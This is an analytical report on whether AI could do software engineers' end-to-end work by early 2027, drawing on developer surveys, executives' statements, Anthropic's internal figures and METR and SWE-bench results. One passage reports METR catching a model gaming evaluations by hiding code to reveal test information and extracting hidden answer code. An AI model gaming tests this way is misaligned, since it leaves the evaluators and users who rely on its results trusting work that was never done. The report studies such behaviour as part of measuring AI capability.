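| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
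| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow (2026) combines the four answers that express some trust in AI's output to get 87%, and compares this with 31% in 2025. The comparison greatly exaggerates the rise because the answer options changed, and a developer who believes AI's output only after checking it now counts as trusting it.

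The 6.6% matters more for Amodei's forecast because end-to-end work involves important decisions, such as whether to release a change to a bank's customers, and few developers trusted AI with those. AI might still decide well, since people may be slow to trust a tool that has recently improved. But developers who check its output are still doing part of the job. The most popular answer also fits Amodei's view that AI is strongest where its results are easy to verify.

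Daily use rose much faster than that kind of trust. In April 2026, Stack Overflow ran a shorter survey with the question "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?" Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents used them daily, up from 14% in 2025. The share was 40% among developers, 50% among senior executives and 52% among software architects, who design systems. Executives may be using agents for tasks such as email, but the people who decide how many engineers to employ were at least as familiar with agents as the engineers were.

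In the main survey, 73% of the people who used coding assistants or agents used them every day. Stack Overflow also reports on its results page that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. That figure seems to cover only people who use AI daily, in which case the share among all developers must be lower. A chart of daily users in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) shows 31% spending four hours or more with AI, 24% two to four hours and 26% one to two hours, a total of 81%.

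Developers mostly used AI to write code in areas they knew well (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. The training company Ardan Labs described a similar contrast in *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026). About 75% of respondents found AI useful for implementation but only 35% for communication, and 46% neither used it for communication nor planned to. In 2026 most developers were keeping the operations and communication parts of end-to-end work for themselves, whether or not a model could have done them.

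There was less doubt about how much code AI wrote. In a survey of web developers by Sacha Greif, who also runs the State of JavaScript surveys, the average share of code that respondents generated with AI rose from 28% to 54% in a year (*The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026*, Greif, 2026). Developers who generated almost all of their code with AI went from the second-smallest group to the largest. The average was still well below 90%, the first of Amodei's five steps, but a large group had passed it.

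### How worried developers were

In a 2025 Stack Overflow survey of more than 49,000 people, conducted before the Davos forecast, 64% of developers did not see AI as a threat to their jobs. That was down from 68% a year earlier, according to *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI*.

By 2026 developers were more pessimistic. Job loss was the AI risk that most worried the web developers in Greif's survey. One commenter noted that developers can be fired even if AI can't do their jobs, because their bosses only have to think it can. This point applies to much of the argument about Amodei's forecast.

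Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* surveyed 5,463 developers between 5 July and 5 September 2026, as the 6-to-12-month window in Amodei's forecast was opening. It asked how likely they were to "have to change careers due to reasons beyond your control" within five years. Of the 5,334 who answered, 26% thought it somewhat or very likely and 50% thought it unlikely. The question didn't mention AI, so the 26% includes people worried about their health or the economy.

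Only 8% of the developers chose "very likely", the answer that anyone who believed the headlines that engineers would be obsolete by January 2027 should have chosen. Few of them can therefore have taken the headlines literally, though they could still have believed what Amodei actually said. A quarter of the developers had been laid off at some point in their careers.

Technology workers were also divided. In July, Segal and Rachitsky (2026) reported in *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* that about half of the workers they surveyed felt more capable and more excited than at any time in their careers, while the other half felt less sure of their value and of whether there was still a place for them. A year earlier, the same survey had found people "burned out, but optimistic".

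Devographics found a similar split, with about half of its respondents positive about AI and roughly 40% negative. Stack Overflow's respondents were more positive, with 62% favourable and 22% unfavourable, but they were asked about using AI tools at work, whereas Devographics asked for an overall opinion of AI. A developer who enjoys using Claude Code but dislikes AI's effect on the industry could therefore answer the two surveys differently.

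None of these samples is random. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. The survey may therefore understate AI use, because many developers now visit the site less for simple questions, and those who ask an AI instead are less likely to see the invitation. Stack Overflow also changed the wording of its question about AI use in 2026 from "in your development process" to "in your role at work", which makes small changes between years hard to interpret.

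### What executives said

Hassabis, the only rival who replied to Amodei on stage, agreed that coding was relatively easy to automate but had doubts about what would come after. Most other executives discussed how many jobs AI would destroy rather than Amodei's forecast. Shontell, who held more than a dozen meetings with senior executives in Davos that week, collected their views.

An executive at a big technology company, whom Shontell didn't name, came closest to agreeing with Amodei. This executive called AI a human "substitute", expected it to take over almost every job one by one, and said many engineers had already stopped writing code. The head of an Asian technology company expected employment to fall steeply for a few years and then rise just as steeply. That executive planned to keep the company's workforce about the same size and move people into new roles. The chief executive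 of an AI start-up thought AI would create more jobs than it replaced.

Bill McDermott runs ServiceNow, a business software company with about 30,000 employees. He told Shontell that he was keeping a vow he had made a few years earlier not to lay people off, even though AI agents were already doing some jobs in his IT department. The people who used to do that work now manage the agents or have retrained for other roles. McDermott's reply is compatible with Amodei's forecast, though people sometimes hear such replies as disagreement. Even if agents did 90% of ServiceNow's engineering, McDermott could keep his vow by finding other work for every engineer.

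David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, thought worry about jobs was far out of proportion to the current employment figures. He feared that pessimism would make the United States lose its race with China. Taso Du Val, whose company Toptal supplies freelancers, was seeing demand rise in many areas. Both were describing the labour market in January, which is weak evidence of what AI would be able to do a year later. Du Val also had a commercial reason to say that companies still needed people.

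Nvidia's Jensen Huang is Amodei's best-known opponent, but his most sweeping criticism came in June 2025, seven months before the Davos forecast, when he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario*). The dispute then was about Amodei's prediction for entry-level office jobs.

Jack Dorsey acted on something like the headline version of the forecast when his payments company, Block, announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026. He said AI was "enabling a new way of working" with smaller teams. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, treat this as "AI washing", in which a company credits AI with cuts it is making for other reasons. Whatever his reasons, Dorsey was talking about how many people his company needed, and did not claim that AI could do an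 engineer's work from start to finish.

Goldman Sachs, a large employer of programmers, responded by buying Anthropic's AI. By mid-February it was using the company's models to build tools that would automate back-office work, but it still needed help from Anthropic engineers, who were working at the bank full time.

Some of the talk about mass job losses later became gentler, including Amodei's. In New York in May, he spoke optimistically about people becoming ten times as productive, but this was a change of emphasis more than a retraction of what he had told Patel about falling demand for engineers. By July, Madhyamam reported, he was again warning that AI's rapid growth would fundamentally change the software industry. OpenAI's charitable foundation had pledged $1 billion in March to soften the effects on some of the jobs it expected AI to destroy, according to Fortune.

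### The fall in software shares

Shares in software companies fell sharply in early February 2026, about two weeks after Davos. Anthropic had triggered the fall at the end of January by releasing plug-ins that equipped Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work, for particular kinds of job, including legal work. Investors sold shares in companies whose software or data served the same customers. The selling then spread to other industries as traders guessed which one AI would threaten next, and it reached real estate services by mid-February.

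Nothing specific connects this to Amodei's forecast, which had been public for two weeks. Investors were worried that customers would stop paying for software, while his forecast was about who would make it. At most, the forecast may have added to the general nervousness, and both it and the plug-ins reflected how good Anthropic's models had become.

If Amodei is right, a software company could gain or lose value. A hypothetical company with $100 million in revenue, $20 million in engineering costs and $60 million in other costs makes a profit of $20 million. If AI does 90% of the engineering at negligible cost, profit rises to $38 million. But competitors can also use AI to build a similar product cheaply. If they force the company to cut its prices by 25% and it sells no more than before, revenue falls to $75 million and profit to $13 million. Shareholders therefore gain from cheaper engineering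 only if something besides the company's code keeps customers from leaving.

In February, investors were evidently worried about the second outcome. Private equity firms had particular reason to worry because they had spent up to $1 trillion buying software companies over the previous decade, including about $300 billion in 2025. Others thought the panic was absurd. Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows business, answered "Nope" to talk of the "death of software."

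Investors also worried that AI would not earn enough to justify its cost, since the four biggest spenders had announced $650 billion of investment for the year. Both fears could come true, because AI could ruin software companies' profits and still be sold too cheaply to recover the cost of building it. Despite these fears, Anthropic raised another $30 billion in the same month at a valuation of $380 billion, about 27 times its annualised revenue.

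### The quotation returns in September

In September 2026, a widely shared post repeated Amodei's eight-month-old quotation from Davos. He doesn't appear to have said it again, and his public warnings that month were about other dangers.

Amodei did not give a new date for AI doing software engineers' work in September, though he and others made predictions with a time span close enough to be mistaken for a repeat of his January forecast. He gave a range of 6 to 12 months in a warning about rogue AI agents, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reported only the more alarming end, "as little as six months". Ma's article of 13 September featured a prediction that AI's capabilities would be "quite scary" within six months to a year, which also did not refer to software engineers' work.

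Reposting the forecast without its date also makes the deadline seem later. Someone who read "six to 12 months away" in mid-September and counted from that day would expect AI to be doing engineers' work between March and September 2027. Amodei's window had opened nearly two months earlier and had about four months left.

The deadline in the headline version of the forecast kept moving later. In October the software engineer Ricardo Pallás wrote that he read every day on X that AI would replace software engineers in six months. In *Good Night, and Good Luck* (2026), he blamed users whom X pays for attention and companies whose valuations rise when AI looks more powerful. He describes himself as pro-AI but objected to the predictions of replacement, which he set out to check against data on software jobs.

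## Evidence from Anthropic's own engineers

Some Anthropic engineers do leave all their coding to Claude, as Amodei said at Davos, but it is less clear how many do and how much of the rest of their job Claude has taken over. Almost all the evidence comes from Anthropic: its employees' posts, a staff survey, its June report *When AI builds itself*, and the prospectus for its share sale.

### Engineers who stopped writing code

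Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, has given the fullest account. In late January 2026 he wrote on X that Claude had written all his code for more than two months and that he didn't "even make small edits by hand" (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their*). So he must have stopped writing code himself around the end of November, when Claude Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's best model.

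He shipped 22 and 27 pull requests on successive days, or about one every 20 minutes if he worked eight hours each day. For each one, he had to decide what he wanted, describe it to an agent and look over the result. He could keep up that pace by running several agents at once, and many of the changes must have been small. He was still working full days, but he spent them directing agents and checking their work.

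An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon also claims to have stopped writing code. One Anthropic employee said in May that it had been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself". Amodei said in another Davos interview that some engineering leads, as well as engineers, now only edit what Claude produces, according to the transcript in Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO访谈* (2026). He did not say how many.

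Cherny is not a typical engineer, even at Anthropic. He can change Claude Code if it gets in his way, and whenever he uses it he is also testing his own product.

He told Nolan that Claude does the tedious work while he gets to "think about what I want to build next". He has also given it some project management, such as messaging colleagues who haven't updated a shared spreadsheet. That is a small chore, but many engineers would count such coordination as part of the work around the code. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*, Amodei says engineers can still edit the code, write the hardest 10% or supervise a group of AI models.

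Somebody has to do that editing. Cherny was replying to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had found that the models make "subtle conceptual errors", overcomplicate code and leave unused code behind.

### How Anthropic built Cowork

Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, is the best-known example of Claude building a whole product. It came out shortly before Davos. Cherny said his team built it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. Amodei gave the same timeframe and said the team had used Claude Opus for almost all of it.

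Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, published his interview in May and said in the headline that AI had developed the feature almost entirely on its own. In its description of the article, the site added that Claude Opus can independently complete 90% of software development. In the transcript, Amodei says only that engineers would still have jobs if they did just 10% of the work.

In Amodei's account of how Cowork began, people played a larger part. They spotted the need and chose the product, and Claude then wrote most of the code. Anthropic had noticed that many non-programmers were using Claude Code to plan projects, sort folders and summarise information. They put up with a command line, where the user types instructions as text, though Amodei called it a terrible interface for them. He took this as a sign of unmet demand, and the company made a friendlier version.

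Cowork was also a favourable case, because it is essentially Claude Code with a new interface, so the hardest part already existed. A week and a half is still very fast for a product that Amodei said did better on its first day than any earlier Anthropic release. But neither he nor Cherny explained who designed it, tested it or decided it was ready.

### What engineers could hand over in August 2025

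In a more systematic study, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of Claude Code sessions. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work.

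Amodei's forecast is about work that AI does from start to finish, so the delegation figure is more relevant than the usage figure. An engineer who uses Claude in 59% of their work and can hand over 20% still steers or checks it in about two-thirds of the work they use it for. But the question was loose, so some respondents may have counted only tasks that needed no checking, while others may have included tasks that needed a quick look.

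The engineers tended to delegate work that was easy to check, self-contained, unimportant or dull. They kept the high-level thinking and the design decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. This division is roughly what Amodei's argument about verifiable tasks would predict, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect engineers to remain necessary for the kind of work these engineers kept. A security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort a talented junior might propose, and it took experience to see the problem.

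Another engineer often found it quicker to do a task than to explain it, because of "a lot of intrinsic information that I just have" about the team's code. Amodei later told Patel that a model can pick up most of this kind of knowledge by reading the codebase. The model this engineer was using in August 2025 evidently couldn't, or couldn't easily enough to be worth the trouble.

Coordination among employees had also begun to change. One employee said that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. Another depended on their team 80% less but still talked to people about the remaining 20%, which they called crucial.

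The work Anthropic's engineers gave Claude was already changing before the forecast. Between February and August 2025, design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use at Anthropic, and building new features rose from 14% to 37%. The number of actions Claude took in a row without a person stepping in rose from about 10 to about 21. The percentages are shares of use, so they don't show how much Claude's design work grew in total.

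The survey has weaknesses, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. Employees were not anonymous when they answered questions about their employer's product. About half responded to posts on the company's internal messaging system, and the rest were the 31% who replied when researchers contacted 207 employees directly. Enthusiasts were probably more likely to take part.

The survey is also old. The best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and Cherny was still writing code. It is most useful as a baseline, because it shows how little of their work most of these engineers could delegate five months before Davos. Anthropic did not report a new answer to the delegation question in June 2026. A new answer would have come closer to testing the forecast than any count of code.

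### Who writes the code

In its June report, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025.

Cherny had claimed in January that "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company came from AI. If both figures were right, Claude's share would have fallen by up to 20 points in four months while the models were improving, which is very unlikely. In the same week as Cherny's post, an Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan a company-wide figure of 70% to 90%.

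Much of the gap probably comes from what each figure counts. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its leaders' estimates that Claude writes 90% or more of the code include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only lines that went into production and that the company could trace to Claude. The remaining lines include some that Claude wrote but the tracing system missed, and some that other software generated automatically, so people didn't type all of them.

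Suppose a company merges 1,000 lines of code. Claude wrote 870 of them, but the company can trace only 820 to Claude. Other programs generated 100, and engineers typed 30. The stricter measure counts only the traced lines, so it puts Claude's share at 82%. But Claude wrote 97% of the 900 lines that either Claude or a person wrote, and an engineer there could truthfully say that hardly anybody writes code by hand. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic doesn't say how many lines fall into each group.

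Readers may also confuse Claude's share of new code with its share of all the code in a product. According to figures Anthropic gave in January, Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. Even if Claude wrote every new line from then on, its share of the total would stay below 100% until someone replaced the older lines written by people.

Even so, Cherny was probably exaggerating. He may have been generalising from his own team, where people had largely stopped typing code, to the whole company. A company spokesperson put the figure as low as 70%.

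Later figures are higher. In its August risk report, Anthropic said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into production, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public prospectus for its share sale, came out on 26 October, and the company amended it a week later. In the amended version, Claude's share of code contributions in September is over 90%, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

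| Period | Source of the figure | What it covers | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Greenblatt's estimate | Merged lines | About 50% |
| January 2026 | Cherny | Code across the company | "Pretty much 100%" |
| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | Code across the company | 70% to 90% |
| May 2026 | June report | Merged lines traced to Claude | Over 80% |
| August 2026 | Risk report | Merged production code | "Large majority" |
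| September 2026 | Amended prospectus | Code contributions | Over 90% |

The September figure deserves more trust than a post on X because investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus. "Contributions" may not mean the same thing as the merged lines in the June report. If it does, Claude's share passed 90% between May and September 2026, up to a year after the six-month deadline in Amodei's March 2025 forecast.

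By September, Anthropic had very probably reached the first of Amodei's five steps and was approaching the second. The Davos forecast requires at least the third step, in which AI does 90% of engineers' end-to-end tasks.

### Finishing open-ended tasks

Anthropic has also tried to measure how often Claude completes a task, which is closer to what Amodei predicted. It sorted employees' Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude then judged each session, counting it as a success if the coding agent had clearly done what the user wanted and had needed no corrections.

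On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Engineers also corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less often than a year earlier.

This is strong evidence that Claude had become much better at engineers' harder tasks, but the 76% itself is less certain. The judge was a version of the model it was judging, so it might miss the same mistakes. Careless checking by engineers would also raise the measured success rate, because they wouldn't correct mistakes they didn't notice. The rate also depends on which tasks engineers gave Claude. They may have learned which ones it handles well, which would raise the rate, or trusted it with harder ones, which would lower it. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the figures in the short term.

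A session is also shorter than most projects. Suppose a project takes four open-ended sessions, each with the same independent chance of success. At a 26% success rate per session, Claude would finish about one project in 200 without a correction. At 76%, it would finish one in three, but an engineer would still have to step in on the other two. To finish nine projects out of ten without help, Claude would need a success rate of about 97% per session.

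Engineers sometimes play only a small part in such projects. In April, Claude, overseen by an engineer, shipped more than 800 fixes that made one kind of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Anthropic offers this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done.

Code also has to be good enough for other people to build on. Anthropic's employees don't all agree on how good Claude's code is, but many thought it was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by the middle of 2026. The company expected it to be better within a year.

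As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck. Claude now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. Anthropic tested this reviewer retrospectively and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the Claude website, all of which Anthropic's engineers had missed. Because it would have missed the rest, the reviewer is a useful addition to human review but can't yet replace it.

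### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's June report also includes a test of judgment, which critics of the forecast think AI lacks. The researchers looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which employees used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. They picked 129 moments when the employee had taken an unhelpful direction before getting back on track.

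They showed Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what each would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model or the person had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, won 64%.

With 129 moments, each result has a margin of error of eight or nine points either way. The improvement is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

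Anthropic points out that the comparison was unfair to the person, because it had deliberately chosen moments when the person did badly. To check whether the judge was biased, it ran the same test on 127 moments when the person had made a strong choice, and the models did better only about 20% of the time.

How Claude would do overall depends on how often people go wrong. Let d be the share of moments when the person's choice is poor, and assume that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview:

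share of moments when Claude chooses better = 0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

If people choose poorly a fifth of the time, Claude does better than they do at 29% of all moments. It does better at more than half of them only if people choose poorly more than 68% of the time, which would be a bad record for skilled researchers. So in the spring of 2026, Claude would have been valuable as a second opinion but usually a poor replacement for the person in charge. It could help most if someone had the judgment to know when to listen to it.

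The test also covers a fairly narrow kind of judgment, such as working out what to try next when a program keeps crashing. That is a large part of debugging, but it requires different judgment from deciding whether a bank should build a new payment system.

An experiment that Anthropic published in April shows how much the choice of goal matters. Anthropic gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the stronger model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and used about $18,000 of computing.

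The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The experiments are good evidence for Amodei's claim that AI can do long, complicated work when it has a clear score to aim for. Most engineers, though, have to find out what the customer wants before anyone can score their work.

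### Who leads the work

In September 2026, two months into the forecast window, Anthropic published a more directly relevant figure, saying that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

In the same month, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions. The two figures differ in scope, since research and development includes work that isn't software engineering. But they suggest that people still led, or shared the lead on, most of the work for which Claude wrote the code.

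The 26% is probably well below Claude's share of the engineers' work, because an AI, like a junior engineer, can do nearly all the work on a project that somebody else leads. It's hard to say whether that share was above half, and nothing Anthropic has published shows that it had reached 90%.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined what Anthropic had said in August about AI speeding up its research. METR, an outside organization with access to private data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models of 15 July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The reviewer thought Anthropic might have understated Claude's effect, whereas people usually suspect the company of exaggerating what Claude can do.

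That threshold concerns the speed of AI development, not who does engineers' work. METR cautioned in its separate October assessment that even on speed, much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several interpretations. METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain about what to conclude from it.

Anthropic may also decide to keep people involved. According to Europa Press, the company told investors in November that it did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build new generations of frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if doing so became technically possible. It was considering changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, to keep humans in charge of development.

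This makes Anthropic harder to use as a test of the forecast. Slow adoption can't explain much there, but a deliberate decision to keep engineers in control could. How much that decision matters depends on how long the oversight takes. AI could still do more than 90% of the work if an engineer spends two hours a week approving Claude's plans, but probably not if engineers have to understand everything Claude builds.

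### Why other companies may differ

In its 2025 study, Anthropic wrote that its findings probably didn't apply to other organisations. Its engineers get new models early, work in a fairly stable industry and help build the technology they were asked about. When Claude fails at something, they can tell the people who train it.

Anthropic's software is also young, since the company dates from 2021. Its engineers don't have to maintain decades-old systems whose developers have retired. Anthropic calls them some of the best in the world at building AI systems, and they are likely to be better than most at noticing Claude's mistakes. An average company would have older code and less expert supervision, both of which make it harder to hand work to an agent.

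Figures from elsewhere were much lower when Cherny made his claim. Salesforce had reported that AI was writing about 30% of its code, and Microsoft's figure was similar. According to Nolan, a study in *Science* found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions on GitHub in the United States, and less in other countries. These numbers cover different periods and kinds of code, and Microsoft's was nine months old. Cherny expected most of the industry to see figures like his "in the coming months", with some companies taking longer. In Greif's survey of web developers later in the year, the average was 54%.

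According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it published the June report, but the report includes results that count against Claude, such as the 20% in the second judgment test.

Because of these differences, AI should be able to take over engineers' work unusually early at Anthropic, so the company's figures are best treated as an upper limit for most other companies. If Claude was leading only about a quarter of research and development there in September, AI is very unlikely to be doing most engineering work across the industry by 20 January 2027.

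## Evidence from tests of end-to-end engineering work

Anthropic's employees choose which tasks to give Claude, so its success rate at Anthropic depends partly on their choices. Outside testers avoid this problem by giving every model the same tasks. METR runs the best-known of these tests, which it uses to measure time horizons.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To find out how long each task takes a person, METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. For most tasks, METR then sets the length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

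A model then attempts every task six times, with tools for reading files and running programs, and software scores the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, there are over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR next fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written like this:

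chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 had a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and it reached 90% only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes or less. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more very short tasks.

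A 50% horizon is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. In that case, three attempts would produce at least one success 88% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, assuming it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, the figure would be only 63%, and someone would still have to recognise which attempt had worked.

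### From minutes to 16 hours

In 2024 the horizons of the best models were still a matter of minutes. They have grown very quickly since then.

| Model | When METR added it to its chart | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
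| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The Opus 4.5 figure comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, and the Opus 4.6 figure comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). METR enlarged its task set and corrected a calculation error while producing these figures, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable.

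When Amodei spoke at Davos, the best published horizon was well under a working day. Less than four months later, it was at least two working days. METR originally found a doubling time of seven months, the figure in that article's title. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it at four months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours in May would reach about 70 hours, or nearly two working weeks, by the end of Amodei's window on 20 January 2027. A model would still fail half the time on tasks of that length.

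The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

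In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found a different problem. For AI, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes two minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive, but not the growth since 2025, because beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, much as METR assumes.

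### Running out of long tasks

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on the same day it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and models were already completing many of them by late 2025, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

METR can find the task length at which a model's success drops to 50% only if the model fails some tasks. If the model passes nearly every task that takes people up to eight hours, the estimate depends on a handful of longer tasks, and one or two results can move it by many hours. Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR has to time people doing them. Having three people attempt a two-week task would take six weeks of skilled work, and some might fail.

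Cheating has also made the results harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR said the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and counted such attempts. A company using an agent that passed tests this way would still need someone to notice that the work hadn't been done.

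On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on the kinds of work that matter for developing AI. These capabilities are also getting harder to measure, according to the paper's full title. The tests included much longer tasks and some that could not be scored automatically. Progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, but the models did worse on work that called for judgment.

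One of the new tasks was to design a test of AI that METR could use. METR's staff scored the designs and found none useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Designing a useful test is research rather than ordinary software engineering, but it resembles the part of an engineer's job that involves deciding what is worth building. Sayash Kapoor, who doubts that AI will replace engineers, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

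### Passing the tests and getting merged

For about two years, AI companies mostly compared their coding models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model gets a project's files and a description of a fault, and has to fix the code so that the program passes tests the model hasn't seen.

By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was scoring 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had already said in February that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The projects and their corrections are public, and models had seen some of the problems during training. Many of the tests that OpenAI checked also rejected correct solutions. A test might, for example, require the exact wording of an error message that the description never mentioned, so a model would pass only if it had memorised the original correction.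 At scores above 90%, a lead of two or three points might mean only that one model remembered more.

Passing SWE-bench's tests was also a low standard. Human maintainers would have rejected half of the AI-written changes that passed, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's shared code, objected to poor quality and to changes that ignored the project's conventions. They also reject many changes written by people, so this rejection rate overstates the AI's disadvantage.

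Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark to test whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that this should now be the test because models have shown they can write correct code. In an earlier version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent worked alone on a single reported problem in a project. Cognition then ran hidden tests on the result and graded it against a maintainer's list of requirements, which covered whether the change worked, whether it broke anything else, and whether it followed the project's style and conventions. An attempt scored zero if it failed any requirement marked as a blocker or if the agent had looked up the solution online.

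In that version, the main score averaged the scores from five attempts at each of the 100 hardest tasks. It was not the share of changes a maintainer would accept. For example, scores of 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 on one task would average 0.5, although three of the five attempts avoided every blocker.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. So the strongest publicly available model was still far from reliably producing changes that a maintainer would accept on hard problems. It would presumably do better on ordinary work, since few engineers work mainly on problems chosen for their difficulty. But somebody had already found and described each problem in the benchmark, and finding and describing problems was much of the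 job at the bank in the earlier example.

### What OpenAI's researchers handed over

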